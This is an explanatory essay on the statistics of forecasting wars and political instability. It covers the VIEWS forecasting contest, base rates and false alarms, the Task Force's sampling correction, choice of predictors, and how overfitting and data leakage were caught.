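In February 2025, part-way through the live period, PRIO reported that the twelve-month benchmark, which anyone could compute in a spreadsheet, ranked ahead of all 13 teams for both countries and grid cells. Two entries followed closely at country level: a model by Randahl and Vegelius of how countries move between states of conflict, and a Bayesian model by Brandt.

The organisers planned to publish a full evaluation in late 2025. According to PRIO, by February 2026 the contest had produced papers on the individual models, a joint article describing its design, and a leaderboard with monthly and overall scores. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, report that their models ranked first on the leaderboard among all contributions for grid cells over the full twelve months. This ranking covers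 only the contestants, so it doesn't show whether the models also overtook the benchmark that had been leading in February.

Their results for 2018–2023 do include the benchmarks. Averaged over the six years, their main model had a CRPS of 0.436 per grid cell, less than 3% better than the 0.448 of the best benchmark, which used the history of a cell and its neighbours. Forecasting no deaths anywhere scored 0.449.

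Mittermaier and colleagues argue that such a small gain can still matter, because over 99% of cells are peaceful in a typical month and almost any forecast gets those right. They tested this by moving some correct predictions of violence to the wrong cells in artificial data. Each additional 10% they misplaced worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. By that standard, their typical lead of 0.007 over each year's best benchmark is equivalent to correctly placing three or four more of every hundred violent cells. That is probably a real improvement, but too small to transform a warning system.

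Mittermaier and colleagues' lead over the benchmark looks much larger than it is on another of the contest's scores. This score adds one imaginary draw to each of eleven death-toll ranges, then depends on how many of a forecast's draws fall into the same range as the actual toll. The addition hardly affects a forecast of 1,000 draws, but it nearly doubles the number in the twelve-month benchmark, which has only twelve. Mittermaier and colleagues give the benchmark a score of about 0.86, while the organisers, who expanded every forecast to 1,000 draws, give it 0.09. Mittermaier and colleagues' own model scores between 0.07 and 0.09, where lower is better, so it is only just ahead on the organisers' figures.

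Their model is also better at predicting where people will die than when. It predicts higher risk for cells near current fighting, and it sometimes gives almost no chance of violence to a cell where many people then die, as it did for one in Cameroon near the Nigerian border.

These rankings are weak evidence of how well the systems forecast new wars. Continuing wars dominate the average score because they cause most of the deaths. Between August 2024 and July 2025, nearly the same period as the live contest, the highest death tolls were in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Sudan, according to figures in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). All of them were already at war when the contest began.

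Forecasters also gain little on the CRPS by warning of an unlikely war. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of a war that kills 1,000 people next month. A forecaster who gives exactly this risk has an expected score of 9.9, while one who rules out any deaths has an expected score of 10 (lower is better). Knowing the risk perfectly improves the expected score by just 1%, and a single large battle elsewhere can easily hide the difference.

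### Is past violence enough?

Some researchers conclude that forecasters should stop treating simple models as mere baselines. An autoregressive model predicts a quantity from its own recent values:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + … + error

where *y*ₜ is, for example, the number of deaths in month *t*. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), who both took part in the VIEWS challenge, report that such models matched or beat more complex ones across several countries and specifications. Adding structural conditions often helped little or made the forecasts worse. They explain this by the nature of war, which they say feeds on itself, comes in bursts and depends on how the fighters adapt to one another in the short term. Slow-changing conditions such as poverty do not drive these movements.

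*Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity* (2026) gives the argument some support. It fits a standard extension of this equation to counts of conflict events in Middle Eastern countries and finds that, in most of these countries, the simple linear model captures much of the link between past and present conflict. But fitting past data is a weaker test than making live forecasts.

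Other researchers report that complex methods do better than VIEWS. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that learns how violence moves through space and time. HydraNet beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on average precision, the main measure for both systems, for all three types of violence tested. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a method that looks for similar patterns in past violence, using the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023 as an example. The VIEWS forecast was something like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, while the new method predicted this for eight. The actual number of such cells was seven. The example covers only one border over six months, and these counts don't show whether the new method picked the right cells.

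These results contradict Chadefaux and Schincariol less than they seem to. HydraNet uses no political or economic data, and the pattern-matching method also works from past deaths. Both improve on VIEWS by making better use of the record of violence, which suggests that the record contains more information than a simple equation can extract. The results do not show that knowing about a country's institutions or economy improves forecasts much. The version of VIEWS that HydraNet beat was also five years old by then.

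The disagreement is mainly about places that already have some violence. In a country that has been at peace for years, every recent value of *y* is zero, so an autoregressive model will give it the same forecast as any other peaceful country. Telling these countries apart requires other information. Conflict Forecast uses newspaper articles and, according to *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, is designed to predict sudden outbreaks in peaceful countries. Structural conditions may also help here, even if they add nothing to a forecast of next month's deaths in Ukraine. We therefore cannot assume that Chadefaux and Schincariol's finding applies to AI risk models, which try to forecast a first catastrophe.

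## What does a low base rate do to an accurate forecast?

When an event is rare, most warnings are false alarms, even if the model is good at telling risky cases from safe ones. In the Task Force's test on 1995–2004, the base rate was 1.7% (21 onsets in 1,246 country-years) and precision was only about 7% (18 of 251 warnings were correct).

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f*, which is the share of stable cases that the model flags:

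precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The Task Force model's recall of 86% and false alarm rate of 19% would be good figures for a common event, but here stable country-years outnumbered onsets by 58 to 1. The table below varies the base rate while keeping recall and the false alarm rate fixed.

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.7 |
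| 10% | 33% | 2 |
| 1.7% (the actual test) | 7% | 13 |
| 0.2% | 0.9% | 111 |

For half its warnings to be correct at the actual base rate, the model would have had to catch the same 18 onsets with only 18 false alarms, flagging 1.5% of the stable country-years instead of 19%.

Someone who never gave a warning would have been right about 98% of these country-years, against the model's 81%, but would have missed every onset. The countries that the model flagged had about four times the base rate of risk, and 24 times the risk of those it did not flag. Analysts could have used the model to narrow their attention from about 125 countries a year to 25 and still have been watching most of the places where instability began.

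### Why the early probabilities were too high

The Task Force's first reports gave some countries far higher probabilities than 7% because of how the researchers sampled their data. They used a *case-control* design, which is common in medicine. A medical researcher compares all the cases of a rare disease with a small random sample of healthy people. The Task Force compared all the onsets of instability with a small random sample of stable country-years. For the 2010 model, Goldstone and colleagues drew three stable country-years for each onset. If an African country had an onset in 1969, for example, they picked three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared data on all four from 1967.

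When an event is rare, collecting every case of it but only a sample of the other cases saves a lot of work and loses little information. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of wars between countries. A list of pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War has 303,814 entries, and only 1,042 of these pairs (0.34%) were at war. One more peaceful pair adds almost nothing to what a researcher already knows about peace, so King and Zeng advise collecting all the wars and seldom more than two to five times as many peaceful cases.

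The drawback is that the sample no longer shows how rare the event is. With three stable cases for every onset, the base rate in the sample is 25%, and a logistic regression fitted to it will give probabilities that average 25%. The estimated weights on the predictors are still sound, but the constant term *a* is too high. King and Zeng recommend a correction that epidemiologists and economists had known since the 1970s:

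corrected *a* = *a* − log[ ((1 − *τ*) / *τ*) × (*s* / (1 − *s*)) ]

Here *s* is the share of onsets in the sample and *τ* is their share in all country-years. Correcting a single forecast only requires multiplying its odds by *τ*/(1 − *τ*) and by (1 − *s*)/*s*.

King (2005) recalls in the blog post *State Failure* that the Task Force had reported a 72% probability of state failure in Brazil. That probability corresponds to odds of 0.72/0.28 = 2.57. King and Zeng's published figures imply that *τ* was about 1.55%, so the corrected odds are 2.57 × (0.0155/0.9845) × (0.75/0.25) = 0.12, or a probability of 11%. The same correction reduced the forecast for Somalia from 45% to 4%.

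King and Zeng found this error in all the country forecasts in the Task Force's 1995 and 1998 reports. Correcting it leaves the countries in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but it changes what the threshold means. The Task Force counted a country as likely to fail if its estimated probability was above 26%, which becomes 1.6% after correction, about the base rate. A threshold that low makes sense if missing a failure is 60 times as bad as raising a false alarm. King and Zeng suspected that the Task Force might have intended a ratio of three. They did not rule out 60, which they thought might even be too low from the point of view of people in a country at risk, and they suggested asking policymakers what ratio they would choose.

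King and Zeng also built a better model, which combined 13 small neural networks and used additional predictors, but they ranked the sampling correction as the change that most affected the results. One of their criticisms may have been too harsh. Task Force members told them that the Task Force had sometimes compared risks using odds ratios, which, unlike probabilities, need no correction. Those comparisons would have been roughly right despite the errors in the probabilities.

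By 2010 the Task Force had learned from this, and Goldstone and colleagues, citing King and Zeng, corrected the model's coefficients before using them to rank countries by risk. In the tenth of their sample with the highest estimated risk, an onset followed in 87% of cases. In the test on all countries, the top tenth contained 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%, so the 87% is not the chance of instability for a country in the top tenth of the world ranking.

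Part of the gap comes from the shortage of stable cases in the sample. Applying the correction to 87%, with a base rate of 1.9% for the whole period, gives about 28%. Most of the rest arises because the top tenth of the sample was much more select than the top tenth of the world. The sample's top tenth held about 35% of the onsets but less than 2% of the stable cases, so it corresponds to roughly the riskiest 2% of all country-years. These figures are approximate because the researchers matched the stable cases to the onsets by region and year.

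Rarity can also cause the opposite error, because ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of events when a dataset has few of them. King and Zeng found this in simulated data with as many as 20,000 cases when only 0.15% of them were events. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, points out that the problem is the small number of events, not their small share. He considers 20 events in 1,000 cases too few and 2,000 in 100,000 plenty, although both are 2%. This fits King and Zeng's result, since 0.15% of 20,000 is only 30 events. The Task Force's 117 onsets fall between the 20 that Allison considers too few and the 200 that he thinks may be enough.

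### The hard problem

A single base rate for all stable countries averages over very different risks. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) measured how often violence breaks out in countries at peace, counting any month with at least one death in armed conflict as violent. Just after violence stopped, its chance of resuming was close to 40% a month. That chance fell to 0.5% after two years of peace and to about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence.

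A forecaster can therefore score well by naming countries that have recently been at war, which most governments could do without a model. Mueller and Rauh's hard problem is to predict violence in countries that have had none for at least ten years. They used an algorithm that groups words by how often they occur together to reduce more than 4 million news articles to 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and politics. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each topic's share of a country's news and the time since the country's last violence. For each month from 2005 to 2020, they forecast outbreaks using only data from before that month. The table shows the AUROC of these forecasts.

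| Information used | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In the hard cases, past violence alone predicted outbreaks barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53. Adding news raised it to 0.79. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is too large to be chance. Across all outbreaks, adding news did not improve the score, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that news was useless.

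The improved ranking still leaves many false alarms. At a base rate of 0.2% a month, a model with the Task Force's recall and false alarm rate would raise about 110 for each outbreak it caught.

### Which cases to count

A *reference class* is the group of cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, criticises statistical models of war for starting from all pairs of countries. Most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about, so almost any warning looks alarmist next to their base rate. Rao prefers to start from international crises, in which leaders see a serious threat, have little time to respond and face a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17% of these crises have reached full-scale war.

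The table shows how far the rate can move with the event and the reference class.

| Event | Reference class | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two countries are at war | All pairs of countries, per year | 0.34% |
| Onset of instability, as the Task Force defines it | Stable countries in 1995–2004, per year | 1.7% |
| At least one death in armed conflict | Countries at peace, per month | 3.8% |
| At least one death in armed conflict | Countries at peace for ten years, per month | 0.2% |
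| Full-scale war | International crises since 1945 | 17% |

A narrower class usually resembles the case at hand more closely. Rao reports that crises that began with violence led to serious clashes or full-scale war 61% of the time, compared with 19% for crises that began with non-violent military moves such as mobilisation. But each added condition leaves fewer past cases. These rates also apply only once a crisis exists, so a forecaster estimating the risk of war next year also needs the probability of a crisis. And researchers who compile a list of past crises already know which ones ended in war, and may recognise those more easily as crises.

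The definition of the event matters just as much. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* describes Conflict Forecast, Mueller and Rauh's public system, which publishes separate forecasts for a threshold of a single death and a threshold of 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. The second threshold means 50 deaths in a country of 100 million people but only one in a country of two million. With the single-death threshold, a large country will tend to look more dangerous simply because more people live there.

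Rates for periods of different lengths are not directly comparable either. A constant risk of 0.2% a month adds up to about 2.4% a year, which is higher than the Task Force's 1.7%, but for a much less serious event. Rates also change over time and differ between regions. Goldstone and colleagues note that the decline in onsets after 1995 was even steeper per country, because there were more independent states by then. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 onsets between 1955 and 2003, and the region covering North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia had 32, although the two regions had roughly equal numbers of stable country-years. All these rates come from counting past events, which an analyst of AI catastrophes cannot do.

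### When is 7% enough to act?

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose an intervention costs *I* and has a probability *e* of preventing a conflict that would otherwise cause a loss *L*. If *p* is the forecast probability of the conflict, the expected benefit is *peL*, so intervening is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *I*/(*eL*).

Mueller and Rauh assume that a conflict costs $100 billion and a month of intervention $1 billion. The formula then gives a threshold of 4% if one intervention in four works, and 20% if one in twenty works. When they applied these assumptions to their forecasts, the thresholds with the lowest total cost were 4.7% and about 20%. The dollar amounts are illustrative, since good estimates of what prevention costs and how often it works are hard to find.

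By this standard, a 7% risk justifies an intervention that works one time in four, but not one that works one time in twenty. But the Task Force's 7% is the risk over a whole year. If $1 billion pays for only one month, covering the year costs $12 billion, and the risk needed to justify the first intervention rises from 4% to 48%. At 7%, a government could still take cheaper steps, such as sending more diplomats or preparing for refugees.

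The 7% is also an average over all the flagged countries. The top tenth of the ranking had a risk of about 11%, while the next tenth had four onsets in about 126 country-years, or 3%. If the threshold is 4%, a government should act on the top tenth but not the next, although four onsets are too few to place the boundary with confidence.

In a country that has had ten years of peace, the risk has to rise more than twentyfold to get from 0.2% to 4.7%. Mueller and Rauh show that such a rise can happen. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk was above the threshold for a long period before violence broke out. It also rose in Lesotho during the political crisis of 2014, which included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt. Lesotho counts as a false alarm because the UCDP data record no conflict death from the crisis, but the warning would still have been useful to a diplomat. The model failed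 to anticipate the violence of August 2020 in Belarus.

Governments often prefer to wait until a civil war has started before they intervene. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, calculate that catching 90% of civil war onsets a year ahead would take about 12 warnings for each correct one, and they think few agencies have the money or attention for that. With a stricter threshold, they estimate five interventions for each war prevented, compared with three if governments wait. They argue that this gain is too small to justify the delay, because stopping a war is much harder than preventing one. On their figures, waiting is better only if interventions lose less than 40% of their effectiveness once fighting has begun, and that doesn't count the people who die in the meantime.

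## Which variables improved the forecasts?

Reducing false alarms requires better predictors. Researchers have proposed dozens, but only a few have clearly improved forecasts: a country's level of development, its type of regime, and recent violence or news of growing tension. Many of the others are statistically significant, but that is a different and easier test than improving forecasts.

### Significance and prediction

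A variable is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce an association as strong as the one in the data. The *p-value* is the probability that chance would do so, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A variable improves prediction if forecasts of new cases are more accurate with it than without it.

Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 country-years, half of them from mountainous countries. Civil wars began in 120 of the mountainous country-years and 80 of the others. If the country-years are independent, the p-value is about 0.004, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance. But ranking countries by whether they are mountainous gives an AUROC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing, because the risk is 2.4% in one group and 1.6% in the other. With ten times as many country-years in the same proportions, the p-value would be close to zero and the AUROC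 would still be 0.55.

### Two famous civil war models

Two models shaped much of the research on civil war in the 2000s. Fearon and Laitin (2003) found little evidence that wars break out where ethnic or political grievances are strongest. They emphasised conditions that help rebels fight a weak state, such as poverty, rough terrain and a large population. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler emphasised the money that rebels can make from natural resources. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, sets out the formulas of both models, which use these variables:

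| | Fearon and Laitin | Collier and Hoeffler |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Income per person, oil exports | Primary commodity exports and their square, economic growth, secondary schooling of boys |
| Society | Ethnic and religious diversity | Social diversity, dominance of one ethnic group |
| Population and geography | Population, mountains, territory in separate pieces | Population and how widely it is dispersed |
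| Politics and history | Earlier war, new state, recent political instability, Polity score | Length of peace since the last war |

Governments paid attention to this work. According to *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, a critique of Collier and Hoeffler, a 2005 report on instability by the British Prime Minister's Strategy Unit contains 17 references to their joint publications.

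In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared each variable's statistical significance with its predictive power in both models. They found that the two often did not match, and concluded that the usual focus on significance can distort researchers' view of what matters most. They warned that without tests on new data, the field was unlikely to get much beyond broad statements that income per person and population are the main causes of civil war.

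They used cross-validation, a form of out-of-sample test. The researcher divides the data at random into several equal groups, fits the model to all but one and scores it on the group left out, repeating this until each group has been left out once. When Kindel repeated the exercise with four groups, Collier and Hoeffler's model had an AUROC of 0.81 and Fearon and Laitin's had one of 0.74. These scores do not show which model is better, because they come from different datasets.

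Both models therefore rank cases much better than chance, yet Kindel describes their predictions as strikingly poor even on the data used to fit them. These judgements are compatible because civil war is so rare that a logistic regression will hardly ever give a country a probability above 50%. If a warning requires a probability above 50%, even a model that ranks cases well will produce almost no warnings.

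In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) ran a stricter test on later years. They fitted Fearon and Laitin's model to data up to 1999 and used it to forecast onsets through 2009. They calculated each country's probability of an onset in 1999, *p*, assumed it stayed constant, and computed the chance of at least one onset within *n* years as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, restarting the count of years after each onset. The table compares the results with the 40 onsets that occurred and the 1,270 country-years without one.

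| Threshold | Onsets caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 29 |
| 10% | 15 | 245 |
| 5% | 24 | 495 |

At the highest threshold, the model correctly predicted two onsets, both in Nigeria, in 2004 and 2009. It gave Nigeria only about a 15% chance of war in any one year, but a cumulative chance of more than 50% over five years.

This method makes the model look worse than it is, because it treats the chance that a war has begun at some point since 1999 as the chance that one begins this year. The chance since 1999 rises in every peaceful country as time passes, and this alone raised the false alarm rate at the 10% threshold from 1% in 2000 to 37% in 2009. The AUROC for each single year largely avoids the problem, since all countries' figures rise together, but it was also unimpressive, ranging from 0.43 to 0.75. The AUROC for the whole decade was 0.65. Fearon and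 Laitin had also set out to explain civil wars, not to forecast them.

Collier and Hoeffler's best-known variable, primary commodity exports, has another weakness. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon showed that minor changes to the sample, or filling in missing values, undermine its link to war even in Collier and Hoeffler's own dataset. Fearon thinks that any remaining association probably comes from oil, and that oil raises the risk for reasons other than giving rebels easy money to start a war. A government that tried to prevent wars by controlling trade in other commodities would have been relying on a very fragile result.

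### What the Task Force rejected

The Task Force chose variables mainly by whether they improved prediction. Goldstone and colleagues dropped variables that were not significant, as well as significant ones that made no appreciable difference to how well the model separated unstable from stable countries. Literacy, urbanisation, income, access to media, inequality, inflation, recession, public debt, ethnic diversity and oil exports were not significant when the researchers added them to the four variables they had chosen.

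They then compared their model with a model using Fearon and Laitin's variables on the same cases, two years before each onset. The table shows the percentage of cases each model classified correctly.

| Event | Cases | Fearon and Laitin's variables | Task Force model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instability | Onsets | 71.3% | 81.7% |
| | Stable | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| Civil war | Onsets | 68.8% | 81.3% |
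| | Stable | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| Adverse regime change | Onsets | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| | Stable | 79.6% | 88.0% |

A difference of ten percentage points matters more than it seems to. At the real base rate of 1.9%, these figures imply that roughly one warning in 22 would be correct with Fearon and Laitin's variables, compared with one in 12 with the Task Force's.

Of Fearon and Laitin's variables, only regime type, income and population were significant in this test. Mountains, oil, and ethnic and religious diversity were not significant, even in a model without the Task Force's own variables.

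The comparison favours the Task Force, whose members had used these same onsets to choose their variables and decide how to measure them. Fearon and Laitin had worked from a different list of wars. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to overfitting, and only a test of both models on later years could show how much. But the Task Force's lead was just as large for civil wars, which Fearon and Laitin had built their model for, so the gap does not come simply from adding other kinds of instability.

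The rejection of income is less convincing than it looks, because the Task Force model already included infant mortality. Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*, report a correlation of −0.82 between income and infant mortality across 175 countries. In their data, countries with higher incomes in 1991 were clearly less likely to have a civil conflict between 1992 and 2017. When they added infant mortality and political rights, the estimated effect of income fell by almost two thirds and was no longer significant.

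Goldstone and colleagues list "high income" among the conditions for stability in their model, although the model uses infant mortality instead. They showed that a second measure of development adds little to the first. That finding neither supports their broader conclusion that political institutions matter and economic conditions do not, nor contradicts the importance that Ward, Greenhill and Bakke gave to income.

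No measure of a country's ethnic composition improved the Task Force model, but state discrimination against a minority did, roughly tripling the odds of civil war. Fearon and Laitin, by contrast, found that discrimination against minority languages or religions did not predict civil war among countries with similar incomes. The two teams measured discrimination differently, so a variable's failure in one model may reflect a poor measure rather than a mistaken theory.

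### Does factionalism already include violence?

The Task Force's most powerful predictor was factional partial democracy. Polity's coding rules describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and add that extreme cases may involve rival governments or civil war. In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) removed the components that contain this category from the Polity index. Without them, the well-known finding that civil war is most common in regimes between autocracy and democracy disappeared. Vreeland concluded that the finding had reflected an unsurprising link between political violence and civil war.

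When Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of unrest from a separate dataset, the Banks survey, regime type kept its effect and the model's accuracy did not change significantly. This only partly answers Vreeland, because if the Banks data omit some of the violence that Polity's coders noticed, the factional category will keep its effect even though part of that effect reflects violence. Goldstone and colleagues do not report a more direct test, which would merge factional partial democracies with the other partial democracies and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

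Their separate results for civil war suggest that the loss could be large. Partial democracies with factionalism had 28.5 times the odds of civil war that full autocracies had. Partial democracies without factionalism had 2.7 times the odds, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 12, so their odds may have been no higher than those of full autocracies. Both kinds of partial democracy had clearly higher odds of adverse regime change than full autocracies.

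The objection weakens a theory about institutions more than it weakens a forecast. Someone who only wants a warning can use low-level violence as a predictor, provided that it occurs before the forecast and the data are available in time. Hindsight is a more serious problem for the forecaster. A coder who knows that a country had a civil war in 1992 may be quicker to see factionalism there in 1990, which would make the model look more accurate on past data than it could be in live use.

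The dispute has not ended. Marshall and Cole, in *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, defend factionalism as the strongest precursor of serious instability, though Marshall's organisation produces the Polity data. Whether regimes between autocracy and democracy are more violent is also unresolved. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, counted over 100 studies with inconclusive findings. They criticise earlier researchers for defining "the middle" arbitrarily and for assuming the shape of the relationship in advance.

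### Where and when

Most of the variables in these models change slowly or not at all. A country's mountains are the same in the year before a war as they were 20 years earlier, and infant mortality usually changes by a few per cent a year. Structural variables like these can show which countries are at risk, but they give nearly the same forecast every year.

The Task Force's model gave strong warnings about where instability would occur, but little information about when. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half the countries that enter the top tenth of risk have an onset of instability within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. A government with that forecast would not know whether to prepare for next year or the next decade. The model was also only slightly more accurate one year before an onset than two years before. If it had picked up signs of an approaching crisis, its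 accuracy should have risen more sharply. Regime type can change suddenly, so it gives the model some information about timing, but the other variables give very little.

Van der Maat (2018) criticises researchers for attributing the timing of wars to noise or random shocks. In this view, any country that can have a civil war will eventually have one. Van der Maat calls this conclusion deeply unsatisfactory, and it is also of little use to anyone deciding when to send mediators.

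Fast-moving variables are better for predicting timing. Recent deaths show whether a war is growing or fading, and Mueller and Rauh's news topics can change within a month. But recent violence does little to improve forecasts for countries that have long been at peace, and this month's news probably contains little information about a war three years away. Structural conditions may be a better guide to wars that far off.

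The choice of cases also explains why two studies seem to disagree about whether past conflict or instability helps predict what follows. Jetter and colleagues searched more than 17 billion combinations of 34 variables and found that past conflict was the most powerful predictor. The Task Force looked for an effect of earlier instability and found none. But 34 of the 175 countries that Jetter and colleagues studied were already in conflict in 1991, and one of their outcomes was any conflict in the following years, including the continuation of an old one. The Task Force excluded countries where instability was under way and counted only onsets, which removes much of what past conflict can predict.

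Jetter and colleagues also found that colonial origin and religion mattered more than economic and political factors. But they compared how well the variables fit a single period, so the finding needs to be tested on later conflicts before forecasters rely on it.

### Testing an input by leaving it out

The most direct way to judge a variable is to remove it, refit the model and compare the two versions' forecasts on new data. If the forecasts are equally good without the variable, it is unnecessary, however small its p-value. This method works for any model whose forecasts can be scored, but the result is easy to misread in three situations.

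When two variables contain similar information, removing either one may not change the forecasts' accuracy. If a model included both income and infant mortality, a modeller who removed only one of them would conclude that development is irrelevant. Removing both would show how much the model depends on development.

An average over all cases can also hide a large loss of performance in the cases that matter most. Leaving out news would not have changed Mueller and Rauh's overall AUROC, but it would have made their forecasts for long-peaceful countries little better than guessing. The modeller therefore has to decide which forecasts matter most before testing which inputs improve them.

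Finally, a variable may have a small effect on average but a large one in a few countries. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not-so-average after all*, give an example from a logistic regression on civil war. In their model, doubling income per person in every country lowers the average risk of an onset from 1.6% to 1.3%. For Indonesia in 1950, it lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, from a starting level of 53%. A logistic model produces this pattern automatically, because the same change in the log odds moves a probability near 50% much further than one near zero. The Indonesia figure is therefore only as reliable as the model's formula, which is hard to check at that level because very few countries have had a forecast that high.

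## How was overfitting caught?

Outside researchers usually caught overfitting by rerunning published analyses with the original data and code. The developers had usually held back test data, but mistakes in how they ran the test had inflated their models' scores. In one case, a model's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.64 after two outsiders corrected how the developers had filled in missing data.

### Five checks

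The table lists the main checks from least to most strict. *Training data* are the data a researcher uses to fit the model.

| Check | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| k-fold cross-validation | Split the data at random into *k* groups and test on each in turn | Changes over time, and near-copies of test cases in the training data |
| Held-out later period | Fit the model to earlier years and test it on later ones | Hindsight in the choice of variables, and luck if the period has few onsets |
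| Refitting year by year | Forecast each year from the years before it, then add that year and refit | The same hindsight, and later corrections to the data |
| Live forecast | Publish the forecast before anyone knows the outcome | A flattering choice of measure afterwards, and success that does not last |
| Retest by others | Outsiders rerun the analysis and try the model on newer years | Errors that the outsiders do not look for |

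Cross-validation that sorts country-years into groups at random ignores time. Mali in 1975 may end up in the training data and Mali in 1976 in the test data. The two are nearly the same case, so a flexible model can do well on 1976 by memorising 1975. The model may also use data from the 1990s to "forecast" a war in the 1970s.

Researchers also use cross-validation both to estimate how accurate a finished model will be on new data and to tune a model, which means trying different settings and keeping those that score best. These two uses are easy to confuse. The best score from tuning is too high to serve as an estimate of accuracy, because the researcher selected it for being high. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, found 42 articles in three leading political science journals since 2010 that mentioned cross-validation. Seventeen used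 the term to mean tuning, and 11 used it to mean estimating accuracy.

They showed the danger with an invented dataset of 2,000 cases, with an event in 5% of them and 90 predictors unrelated to the event. Correct cross-validation gave scores close to those from guessing. Then they balanced the data by discarding most of the cases without an event before splitting the rest into groups. This time the scores were too high, partly because the test groups no longer resembled the real data, in which the event is rare.

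Testing a model on years after those it was fitted to keeps later data out of the fitting. It cannot remove hindsight, because the researcher usually knows what happened in those years, as the Task Force did when it tested its model on 1995–2004. Refitting the model every year is closer to what a working forecaster does, but it has the same weakness. It also tends to use today's version of the data, which includes corrections that nobody had at the time.

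Only a live forecast completely removes hindsight, but it is slow, and the developer can still choose the most favourable measure after seeing the results. Outsiders who retest the model can choose their own measure and check whether its early success lasted.

### Kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 fields, from medicine to computer security, that had found errors in 329 papers in total. Leakage occurred in every field. They distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

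- The researcher does not keep training and test data apart. There may be no test data at all, or copies of the same case in both sets. The researcher may also prepare the two sets together or, like the Task Force, use both to choose the variables.
- A predictor gives away the outcome. In one medical study, researchers predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.
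- The test cases differ from the cases that the researcher's claim is about. They may come from earlier years than the training data, be closely related to them, or leave out the difficult cases.

### Neural networks for war

Gary King and Langche Zeng, who found the Task Force's sampling error, also had to defend a model of their own. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (Beck, King and Zeng, 2000) tries to explain why statistical studies of war between countries kept producing different results. It conjectures that the causes of war have almost no effect on most pairs of countries and a large effect on the few that are already close to fighting. Slightly more democracy would hardly change the risk of war between Swaziland and St Lucia, but it might greatly reduce the risk between Iran and Iraq. Logistic regression can represent such differences only to a limited extent,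 so the paper uses a neural network that combines about 25 logistic curves.

Their data covered 1947 to 1989 and had one entry per year for each pair of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. A new military dispute began in 4.1% of the 23,529 entries. They chose the number of curves by repeatedly splitting the data for 1947–1985. They looked at the data for 1986–1989 only once, after settling on a model.

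Those four years had 84 new disputes. With a 50% threshold, the network correctly predicted 14 of them, a recall of 17%, and raised 14 false alarms. Logistic regression with the same variables predicted none of them. The network's recall had been 25% on its training data, and Beck and colleagues attributed the drop to either slight overfitting or a change in the world after 1985.

The 50% threshold makes logistic regression look worse than it was, as it did with the two famous civil war models. Beck and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that no other threshold would bring logistic regression close to the network's performance.

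Scott de Marchi, Christopher Gelpi and Jeffrey Grynaviski disputed the 2000 paper *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*. In *Untangling Neural Nets* (2004), they reported that neural networks did not do substantially better than logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis, another simple method. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication of the 2000 paper.

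That label leaves out the reply from Beck, King and Zeng (2004), who reanalysed the same data in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* and again found that the network forecast better. By their account, it improved on logistic regression by as much as logistic regression improved on a model with no theoretical variables. They also accused their critics of judging the two kinds of model by different criteria, and of assuming, rather than estimating, democracy's effect on war in their version of logistic regression.

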